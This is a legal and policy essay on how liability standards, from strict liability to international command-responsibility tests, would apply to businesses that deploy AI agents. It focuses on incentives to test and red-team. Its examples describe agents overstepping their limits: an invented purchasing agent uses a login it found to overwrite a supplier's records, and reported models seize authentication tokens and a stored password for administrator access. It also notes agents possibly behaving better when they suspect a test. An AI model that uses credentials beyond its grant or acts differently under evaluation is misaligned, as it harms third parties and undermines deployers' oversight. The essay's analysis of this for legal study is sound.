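Strict liability for developers alone would give deployers less reason to be careful. If Anthropic had to pay for the PocketOS deletion regardless of fault, PocketOS would have less reason to keep a powerful token out of the files its agent could read. A court could reduce the award to reflect the deployer's carelessness, but it would then have to decide what PocketOS knew about the token. Future of Life Institute's second model bill, the *Frontier AI Products Liability Act* (2026), starts from the finding that product liability rules made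 for physical goods have given inconsistent results for software. According to the Institute's summary (Future of Life Institute, 2026), developers, distributors and deployers could all be liable, each in proportion to its actual contribution to the harm. This would also raise the question of what the deployer knew, because it would be odd to measure its contribution without considering the warnings it had ignored.

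Knowledge also affects the size of the award. In *Benavides*, most of the award against Tesla was punitive damages, which depend on how blameworthy the company was. A strictly liable developer would therefore still fight over its test results and incident reports, though a victim who wanted only compensation could win without them.

Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argues that the AI LEAD Act and another Hawley bill would set back American AI and the economy. Strict liability would raise the price of some agents and keep others off the market, and small companies might not be able to insure themselves. But if the law doesn't shift the losses, the marketplace's sellers bear them, though they neither chose the agent nor saved any wages by using it.

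A developer with enough bargaining power might also pass its liability on to customers through an indemnity clause, which requires one party to cover the other's losses. The marketplace could then have to pay for faults in a model that it can't inspect or retrain. Both of the Institute's bills would void contracts that shift a frontier developer's liability in this way. The AI LEAD Act would stop developers from unreasonably limiting their liability in contracts with deployers, but it doesn't expressly ban indemnities.

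## Does a notice rule punish the organisations that test?

Under strict liability, ignorance is no defence. Most of the other rules depend on what a deployer knew, which gives deployers a reason not to find out. Suppose two online marketplaces use the same refund agent with the same fault. One runs 400 test complaints, finds wrongful refunds and writes a report. The other runs no tests and keeps no logs. When sellers sue, the first has to explain its report, while the second can truthfully say it had no warning. A rule that counts only the information a deployer already had therefore gives the careless marketplace the better defence.

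Wagner (1997), in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, concluded that it was "only rational for manufacturers to choose ignorance" about the dangers of their chemicals. A victim needs scientific research to prove that a chemical caused an illness, and the manufacturer is usually best placed to do it. A manufacturer that does no research will seldom face a successful claim, while one that tests and finds a danger has produced evidence for the victims' lawyers. Some courts excused manufacturers whose testing was state of the art, but a programme that fell slightly short earned no protection, and claimants could still use its results. Wagner also reported that no toxicity research was available for over 80% of chemicals in commerce. That figure is consistent with the argument but doesn't prove it, since companies would skip some expensive tests under any rule.

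Meta's recent trials look like a warning to anyone who commissions research. The company lost two cases over harm to children in March 2026. According to a CNBC article that Currier reposted, a former executive who testified in both said that Meta's internal findings seemed to contradict its public image. Meta had begun restricting its research teams some years earlier, after a researcher became a whistleblower. In a Tennessee trial, one of its analysts told jurors that outsiders would misinterpret its user research if Meta published it, according to Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury*. Olson (2026), in *Meta's $42B in penalties is a warning to AI*, expects records of internal warnings and testing to shape AI cases too, and thinks that companies that only use AI could face lawsuits.

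The research seems to have hurt Meta mainly because the company's public claims and conduct didn't match its findings. But a manager deciding whether to commission a test can't be sure that the company will act on the result.

### What testing costs under each rule

Suppose there is a 20% chance that the marketplace's new agent has a fault that would cost sellers $100,000 in its first year. A $2,000 test would certainly reveal the fault, and a $10,000 repair would prevent 90% of the losses. If the marketplace tests, it expects to spend $4,000, which is the price of the test plus 20% of the price of the repair. It may also have to compensate sellers for the losses that the repair doesn't prevent, which average $2,000.

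| Rule | Expected cost without testing | Expected cost with testing and repair |
|---|---|---|
| Reason to know | $0 | $4,000 to $6,000 |
| Should have known | $10,000, if the sellers would win half the time | $4,000 to $6,000 |
| Strict liability | $20,000 | $6,000 |

Testing would cut the sellers' expected losses from $20,000 to $2,000, so it is worth spending $4,000 on. Under "reason to know", however, the marketplace saves money by not testing. Testing and then ignoring the result is its most expensive choice, at $22,000. The rule therefore gives a deployer a strong reason to repair a fault it has found, but also a reason not to look for one.

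Under a "should have known" rule, the marketplace's incentive to test depends on how likely the sellers are to prove that a careful business would have tested and found the fault. Testing is cheaper than not testing if that likelihood is above a threshold of 20% to 30%, which depends on whether the marketplace also has to pay for the remaining losses.

Strict liability gives the strongest incentive to test, but only if victims can trace their losses. If the sellers trace and claim only a fifth of them, the marketplace expects to pay $4,000 without testing and $4,400 with it. *When Less Liability May Mean More Precaution* (Dana, 2010) gives a more extreme example, in which a harmful product is already on sale. An almost free test would reveal the harm, and the company would withdraw the product and pay $3 million. If the company doesn't test, its liability could eventually reach $400 million,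 but there is only a 0.7% chance that anyone will link the harm to the product. The expected cost is $2.8 million, so the company expects to save $200,000 by not testing.

This complicates the economic case for strict liability. *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle, 2014) summarises earlier models in which strict liability leads companies to acquire the right amount of information, while the result under negligence depends on the details of the rule. Wagner objects that one of these models, by the economist Steven Shavell, wrongly assumes that victims can get the evidence elsewhere. Bajtelsmit and Thistle add that insurance can make ignorance more attractive, because a company that learns its activity is dangerous may face a higher premium, while one that doesn't know pays a premium based on the average risk.

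The objection is weaker for a refund agent than for a chemical. A seller can see a missing payment within days, and the first complaint puts the marketplace on notice whether or not it ran tests. The marketplace also has commercial reasons to find out whether its agent works. But if the agent copies customer records from a courier's website, the courier may never notice. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) argues that AI cases often end in settlement or dismissal because the decisive facts are inside proprietary models, platform logs and protected databases. If the deployer keeps no logs, harm such as the copying of records is even harder to trace.

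### A duty to test

The most direct remedy is to treat deployers as knowing what a reasonable test would have shown. The international tribunals disagreed about whether commanders had a comparable duty to inquire, but a civil court can impose such a duty on a business without convicting anyone of a crime.

The duty should grow with the agent's powers. An agent that only drafts replies for an employee to send needs a short trial. One that pays refunds needs a few hundred test complaints, some of them dishonest. Before an agent gets access to a client's live database, the deployer should test on a copy how it handles destructive commands.

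It is hard to prove what a missing test would have revealed. Dana cites the law professor Mark Geistfeld, who calls this burden "extraordinarily demanding" and thinks it protects manufacturers from liability even for many risks they could have discovered. The burden should be lighter with AI agents. Nobody can quickly reconstruct decades of exposure to a chemical, but a seller's expert could run 400 complaints through the refund agent afterwards, if the same model is still available and the marketplace kept the agent's instructions and settings.

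If a deployer neither tested the agent nor kept those records, a court could presume that a reasonable test would have found the fault, and let the deployer prove otherwise. Americans for Responsible Innovation suggests a similar presumption against developers when an agent causes injury by departing from published reliability methods or industry best practice.

A duty to test can also lead deployers to design tests that their agents will pass. A marketplace could test its agent on 400 easy complaints and file the perfect score. Courts would then have to examine what the tests covered, which would require expert evidence and make small claims expensive.

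### Keeping findings out of court

Companies can also try to reduce the legal risk of testing by keeping the results confidential. IAPP's *Applying legal privilege protection for red teaming, assessing generative AI systems* notes that thorough red-teaming leaves a considerable paper trail, which companies may hesitate to create if opponents can use it in court. It discusses attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communications between lawyers and their clients. A company might have its lawyer commission the red team so that the findings form part of legal advice.

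Privilege gives companies limited protection. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court held that privilege covers communications, not the underlying facts, so an engineer who saw the agent pay wrongful refunds could still have to testify about them. Lawyers also preserve privilege by restricting who reads a report, which may keep it from the people who could fix the agent. A deployer that wants to use its tests to show it was careful will normally have to give up the privilege.

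US states and the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) have tried broader protection in environmental law. Starting with Oregon in 1993, many states made companies' internal environmental audits privileged. The EPA instead adopted a policy in 1995 of reducing penalties for companies that found, disclosed and promptly corrected their own violations. In *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004) compared the violations companies disclosed under this policy with those the EPA found through ordinary enforcement. The disclosed violations were typically minor, and more likely to concern reporting than emissions.

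This comparison can't show whether companies had fewer serious violations or kept them quiet, but it is a reason to doubt that leniency gets companies to disclose their worst problems. A 1995 Price Waterhouse survey suggests that companies also audit because they fear discovery. More than 90% of the companies that conducted audits said one reason was to find violations before government inspectors did.

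### Repairs and Rule 407

Federal Rule of Evidence 407 addresses a similar fear, that companies will leave a danger in place because fixing it would look like admitting fault. The rule, as reproduced in Justia's *Rule 407. Subsequent Remedial Measures*, bars claimants from proving negligence, a defect or the need for a warning with evidence of later measures that would have made the injury less likely. They can still use that evidence for other purposes, such as proving that a precaution was feasible when the defendant disputes this. After the PocketOS deletion, Railway added a 48-hour delay before deletions took effect. In a federal lawsuit, PocketOS couldn't use that change to prove that Railway had been negligent, but could use it if Railway argued that the delay had been impossible.

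Rule 407 does little for deployers that test early. According to the official notes in Justia's *2010 US Code* (2010), the rule covers only measures taken after the event that caused the harm. Suppose the marketplace finds the fault in March and adds a receipt check in April, but the agent still pays a wrongful refund in May. The rule wouldn't stop the seller from using the April repair as evidence that the marketplace knew of the problem. Many courts also hold that the rule protects a repair but not the investigation that led to it.

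The rule may also have little effect on behaviour. *Rationale*, a discussion of the rule's purpose, suggests that a lawyer would tell the owner of a dangerous property to repair it anyway, because the earlier accident has already put the owner on notice.

A better protection for testers would leave the evidence available but limit what a court can infer from it. If a deployer found a fault, repaired it and retested the agent before any harm occurred, the court would not treat the original finding as proof of carelessness. The ICTY judges reasoned similarly about the earlier crime that Hadžihasanović had dealt with properly. Some deployers would make token repairs to qualify, such as adding a sentence to the agent's instructions. The second test would expose many of these, and the sellers could still use the report to argue that the repair was inadequate.

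### Immunity in exchange for audits

Americans for Responsible Innovation examines two 2025 proposals that go further. California's SB 813 would let private organisations, chartered by the state's attorney general, audit and certify developers. Certified developers would have a defence against claims for personal injury or property damage. The federal RISE Act would protect developers from claims over errors their systems make when used by licensed professionals such as doctors or accountants. In return, developers would have to publish and update documentation on matters such as failure modes and limitations. The protection would not cover recklessness or fraud.

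Certifiers need paying clients, so they may compete by being lenient. An audit may also be out of date within weeks or months, and the attorney general may lack the expertise to notice. The report therefore considers narrower protection. The law could limit immunity to one setting, cap damages, or block only claims by parties that have a contract with the developer. The last option seems fairest because it would block claims by the marketplace, which chose to use the agent, but not claims by its sellers, who didn't.

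Dana warns that immunity can also change when companies test. If it covers only faults found after a product goes on sale, testing after the launch becomes cheaper relative to testing before it, and some companies may wait, exposing customers to dangers that earlier tests could have caught. Dana would therefore give relief only to companies that test at both stages, and would still let victims sue a company that knew of a danger and failed to respond properly. The companies would also have to carry insurance and make key results public.

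That exception is essential for AI agents. Without it, the marketplace could pass an audit, receive ten complaints about wrongful refunds and keep the agent running at no legal risk.

### Reporting without blame

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the mountain on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no national system for warning other airlines.

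The United States created the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots and others send reports to NASA, which removes identifying details before sharing them. The regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, generally waives penalties for an inadvertent violation if the person reported it within ten days. The waiver doesn't cover accidents or crimes. Pilots can trust the system more easily because NASA, which runs it, has no power to punish them.

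The system has collected more than two million reports, so the arrangement encourages people to report. The total doesn't show how many accidents the system prevented or, because reporting is voluntary, how often each type of error happens. The waiver protects people from the FAA's penalties but not from victims' claims for compensation, so it is a much smaller concession than the immunity in SB 813.

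Deployers could share reports of AI agent failures in the same way, so that one company's near miss would warn the others. But anonymity is harder to preserve, because a useful report has to name the model and describe the agent's tools. Those details may identify the deployer, especially if few companies use that agent for that task. Deployers might also be reluctant to receive reports that put them on notice, so the law would have to require them to check the reporting system whether or not they had joined it.

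### One warning among thousands

A deployer that keeps logs also risks having one ignored warning look obvious after an accident, an effect psychologists call hindsight bias. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight*, Fischhoff (1975) gave people an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. People who weren't told how it ended put the chance of a British victory at about 34% on average, while those told that the British had won put it at about 57%, although Fischhoff had asked them to judge from the events before the outcome.

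*Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (Kamin and Rachlinski, 1995) tested how hindsight affects judgements of negligence. Some participants were asked whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding, and 24% said it should. Others were told that the city had not taken the precaution and that a flood had followed, and 57% of them found the city negligent. An instruction warning participants about hindsight made no significant difference. This was a simulation, and real jurors hear more evidence and deliberate together, but a gap that large is hard to dismiss. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) asserts that jurors in AI cases "substitute hindsight for engineering judgement", but this is practitioners' opinion, not experimental evidence.

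Suppose the refund agent logs "no return receipt found" 10,000 times a year and pays the buyer anyway in fifty of them. A seller's lawyer will show jurors the one entry that preceded the seller's loss. The marketplace should be able to show them the other 9,999, because a careful employee who read only that entry would have had little reason to expect a wrongful payment. But the marketplace could have used simple software to find every case in which the agent recorded no receipt and then paid.

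For a large claim, the court could give independent reviewers a sample of log entries without telling them which one preceded the harm, and ask which they would have investigated. That would be too expensive for a dispute over a $30 refund. In smaller cases, the deployer's best protection is probably to record, before any harm occurs, which warnings it checked and why. Monroy similarly advises companies to document their risk controls.

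### Deployers too small to test

A small shop can't test an agent as thoroughly as a large marketplace can. If it handles fifty complaints a month, the 3,000 clean runs needed to rule out a failure rate of 0.1% would equal five years of its complaints. An agent that failed at that rate would make only one wrongful refund every twenty months. The shop can reasonably test the agent on a few dozen complaints, cap refunds at $50 and check the payments each week.

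Small size is a much weaker excuse when the agent is powerful. A two-person firm that lets an agent modify its clients' databases could cause as much damage as a large company. If the small firm can't afford to test what the agent does with that access, it should withhold the access or require a person to approve each deletion.

The shop still depends on the developer for faults in the model itself. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that developers can often prevent harm more cheaply than users because they control the system's design, training data and safety measures. Developers can also test a model once and tell thousands of customers what they found. But under *Rule 407 Texas Rules of Evidence*, a manufacturer's written notice to a purchaser about a defect can be used to prove that defect. If courts applied this rule to AI agents, a developer might send a vague message instead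 of the specific warning the shop needs. A legal duty to send specific warnings would help, as long as the penalty for silence exceeded the likely cost of admitting the fault.

Treating a small deployer as knowing too much could also defeat its claim against the developer. Americans for Responsible Innovation counts four states and the District of Columbia where claimants generally recover nothing if they were even 1% at fault. In 33 other states, they recover nothing once their share of the fault reaches about half. A developer could point to a warning deep in a system card and argue that the deployer should have acted on it. If a court in Virginia, one of the four states, accepted that argument, the deployer might have to bear the whole loss, even though the developer knew more about the fault and was the only one who could remove it.

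## How would each standard decide the same case?

In this invented case, a wholesaler of kitchen equipment uses an AI agent to buy stock. The agent runs 4,000 times a month, and each time it compares suppliers' prices, places an order and files the confirmation.

In January the model's developer publishes a system card, which reports that the model sometimes uses credentials nobody gave it. In March the wholesaler's red team runs the agent 200 times in a copy of the purchasing system. In one run, the agent uses an employee's login that it found in a folder. The red team's report goes to the security team, which checks the company's software but can't change the agent's permissions, and the security team doesn't pass it on. In April another company discloses a loss caused by an agent running on the same model, which had used a stray password.

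In May the wholesaler's agent fails to place an order in the normal way. One of the wholesaler's technicians had left an administrator login for a supplier's stock system in a shared folder. The agent finds the login and uses it to overwrite the supplier's records. The supplier wants compensation.

Real models have behaved in similar ways. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 4.6 Found a Gym API Flaw*, Anthropic warned in the model's February 2026 system card that it could be "overly agentic" and take risky actions without asking. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* quotes another warning about "aggressive acquisition of authentication tokens" during internal use. SecurityWeek reports that in one cybersecurity test, the model took a password stored on an outside party's system and used it to gain administrator access.

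### What one failure in 200 runs implies

One failure in 200 runs is a rate of 0.5%, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.01% to 2.8%. At 4,000 runs a month, the best estimate is about 20 uses of somebody else's login each month, though anything from under one to about 110 is plausible. Even at the bottom of that range, there is a better than even chance that the agent would do it at least once across April and May. Most of these uses might harm nobody.

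The live rate could also be quite different from the test rate. If the red team left a login within reach in every run, but only one real order in ten offers one, the estimate falls to two a month. It rises if the real folders contain more logins than the copy did, or if the agent behaves better when it suspects a test. The test set-up can also matter a great deal. TechRepublic's headline figure, that Opus 4.6 exploited a flaw in nine of ten tests, comes from one agent build and one synthetic application, with the model's extended reasoning switched off. The researchers thought more reasoning would probably have led it to refuse more often.

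The wholesaler's own logs were a better source of evidence. By the end of March the agent had run about 12,000 times that year, so at a rate of 0.5% the logs would have contained about 60 uses of other people's logins. Software could have searched for them, though one search might not have been enough. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts that left out a set of relevant runs. Anthropic found those runs in August, and they contained an incident from January. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as serious.

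### Did the wholesaler have effective control?

The wholesaler couldn't retrain the model, but it could have deleted the login, limited which folders the agent could read, required an employee to approve changes to suppliers' systems, or suspended the agent. TechRepublic recommends similar measures to companies that deploy agents. The wholesaler had both the formal power and the practical ability to take these steps. The judges who sent Bemba's case to trial looked at both when deciding what a commander could have done, as extracts from the Case Matrix Network show.

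The wholesaler's security team had the information, while its operations manager had the power to change the agent's permissions. This division doesn't affect the wholesaler's control, because both work for it. The supplier also had some control, because it had issued an administrator login when a more limited one might have been enough. That could reduce the supplier's compensation, but the wholesaler still had effective control, because such control need not be exclusive.

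### Eight standards, one set of facts

The ICTY and ICC rules were written for people accused of international crimes, so the table uses only their tests for knowledge. It shows whether the wholesaler would be responsible for the damage in May under each standard. In the table, what employees learn in their jobs counts as the company's knowledge.

| Standard | Made for | Responsible? | Deciding fact |
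|---|---|---|---|
| Actual knowledge | Individuals, in criminal and civil law | No | Nobody knew that the agent would do this |
| Wilful blindness | Individuals, originally in criminal law | No | Nobody avoided the report on purpose |
| Reason to know (ICTY) | Individuals accused of international crimes | Yes | The March report called for inquiry |
| Should have known (ICC, commanders) | Individuals accused of international crimes | Yes | The report had no route to anyone who could act |
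| Consciously disregarded clear information (ICC, other superiors) | Individuals accused of international crimes | No | One failure in 200 did not clearly indicate the damage |
| Negligence | People and companies, mostly in civil law | Yes | The login stayed in the folder after March |
| Recklessness | Individuals, mostly in criminal law | Probably not | The people who knew of the risk could not change the permissions |
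| Strict liability | People and companies, mostly in civil law | Yes | The agent caused the damage |

The supplier might argue that the company had actual knowledge because, if it expected 20 such events a month, it knew that some would happen. But the plausible range starts below one a month, and an unauthorised login is not the same as damaged records, so nobody was practically certain of the damage. The tribunals inferred actual knowledge from circumstances such as the number, place and method of the crimes. According to the Case Matrix Network, though, actual knowledge had to be the only reasonable inference, and some trial judges required stronger proof for civilian superiors. One failure in a test falls well short of that standard.

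Under the wilful blindness standard, the deployer is not deemed to have known about the failure, because the report stayed with the security team through poor organisation, not by design. The result could have been different if the operations manager had suspected a serious problem and told the security team not to send any reports about the agent.

The ICTY's standard is much easier to meet. The report concerned the wholesaler's own agent, and the risk need not be strong, so the wide interval around 0.5% is no defence. The wholesaler's best reply comes from Krnojelac's case, in which notice of beatings was not automatically notice of torture. By the same reasoning, notice that an agent borrows logins is not automatically notice that it will damage records. The April disclosure largely rebuts this, because it showed what an agent can do with a stray password.

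The ICC's standard for commanders leads to the same result for a different reason. As Amnesty International's *Amicus Curiae Observations on Superior Responsibility* (2009) argues, the standard makes superiors responsible for ensuring that information reaches them, and the wholesaler had no arrangement for this. If the wholesaler had required the security team to send every finding to the operations manager, and one report had failed to arrive, it would have had a reasonable defence.

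At the Rome conference, the US delegate defended a negligence standard for commanders, arguing that they are in charge of "an inherently lethal force". A purchasing agent probably does not justify so strict a standard.

The ICC's standard for other superiors fits a wholesaler's managers better, and under it the supplier loses. Purchasing is within the managers' responsibility and control, as Public.Law's *Rome Statute* requires, so the difficulty is the information requirement. According to Boas, Bischoff and Reid (2007), in *Forms of Responsibility in International Criminal Law*, "clearly indicated" probably describes information so plain that no further investigation is needed. The March report was a reason to investigate, so it meets the ICTY's test but not this one. In addition, no manager had the report, so none could consciously disregard it.

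Negligence is the supplier's most practical claim, at least where courts allow it for purely financial losses. Deleting a login takes almost no effort, and after March the company had a specific reason to do it.

Recklessness is the hardest standard to apply to this case. The security team knew of the risk but couldn't restrict the agent, and the operations manager, who could have restricted it, wasn't told of the risk or otherwise aware of it. A court that let jurors combine employees' knowledge, as in the Bank of New England case, might find the company reckless. But the objection to combining knowledge is persuasive here, because nobody who let the agent continue was aware of the danger.

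Under strict liability, the deployer would be liable whatever it knew, although current law seldom imposes this standard on a business in its position. Strict liability is also the standard furthest from command responsibility. In the Čelebići extracts published by the IRMCT, the appeal judges declined to call superior responsibility "vicarious liability" because the term might suggest liability without proof of knowledge.

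The results differ for the chief executive personally. A report in the security team's files probably wasn't available to the chief executive, who may therefore have lacked reason to know unless the January card or the April news was enough. Under the ICC's standard for commanders, the chief executive could still be responsible for running a company in which such reports weren't passed on.

### Changing one fact at a time

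Each column below changes one fact and leaves the rest of the case as it was.

| Standard | Original case | No red team | Report reached the chief executive | Login removed, agent found another | April loss involved a different model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual knowledge | No | No | No | No | No |
| Wilful blindness | No | No | No | No | No |
| Reason to know | Yes | Probably | Yes | Depends on the response | Yes |
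| Should have known | Yes | Probably | Yes | Depends on the response | Yes |
| Consciously disregarded | No | No | Doubtful | No | No |
| Negligence | Yes | Probably | Yes | Depends on the response | Yes |
| Recklessness | Probably not | No | Probably | No | Probably not |
| Strict liability | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Suppose the wholesaler had never run a red team. It would still have had the system card for its own model and, from April, news of a loss involving that model. Together these would probably have given it reason to know, but a month later than in the original case and on weaker evidence. The card alone might not have been enough.

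Under negligence, the supplier would have to show that reasonable care would have revealed the danger. Suppose its expert tests the agent afterwards and confirms a failure rate of 0.5%. A test of 200 runs would have had about a 63% chance of catching the fault. That meets the civil standard of "more likely than not" but falls far short of proof beyond reasonable doubt. A test of 600 runs would have had a 95% chance. The supplier could more simply argue that anyone who searched the shared folders for passwords would have found the administrator login. That argument also works under the ICC's standard for commanders.

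The wholesaler could be found wilfully blind if it skipped the red-team test because a manager strongly suspected the fault and didn't want proof of it. Skipping the test only to save money would not be enough.

If the March report reached the chief executive, who let the agent continue unchanged, a finding of recklessness becomes likely. The person with power over the agent would then have known of the risk, and by May the April loss would have made that risk harder to dismiss. The chief executive would also personally have had reason to know of the risk even if they never opened the report, but recklessness requires that they actually understood it.

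Even then, it is doubtful whether the case meets the ICC's standard for other superiors. The chief executive consciously disregarded the information, but one failure in 200 runs may not clearly indicate that the agent will damage a supplier's records. Boas and colleagues allow that "clearly indicate" might prove little stricter than the ICTY's wording, in which case the chief executive could be responsible. The case would be much stronger if the test were repeated and the agent took logins in a dozen runs and used them to alter records.

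Suppose a technician deleted the administrator login in April because of the report, but the agent found another one in an old spreadsheet in May. The wholesaler clearly had notice, so the dispute is about its response. In the International Criminal Court's *The Prosecutor v. Jean-Pierre Bemba Gombo* (2018), the majority judged a commander's measures partly by what he knew or should have known at the time. The duty is only to make a proper effort, as Mbokani argues, so the agent's discovery of another login doesn't prove that the wholesaler failed.

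What the technician did about other logins therefore matters most. The report described a tendency to use any login within reach, so if the technician deleted a single login and looked no further, the response didn't match the warning. If the wholesaler searched every folder the agent could read, ran the test again and missed one login in a spreadsheet, it has a good defence under all three standards marked "depends". The supplier could answer that requiring approval for changes to its records would have stopped the agent whichever login it found. Whether the wholesaler should have required approval depends on how many orders need such changes. If almost none do, approval would have added very little work.

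Finally, suppose that the April loss involved a different model. News about another company's model is closer to information about the general situation, which the Rwanda tribunal's appeal judges did not treat as notice. The results would not change, because the March report concerned the wholesaler's own agent, and the April loss still showed what an agent can do with a stray password, whichever model it runs on. The difference would matter much more if the wholesaler had also run no red team. With only the January card and a report about another company's model, it would have a much stronger plea that it had no reason to know.
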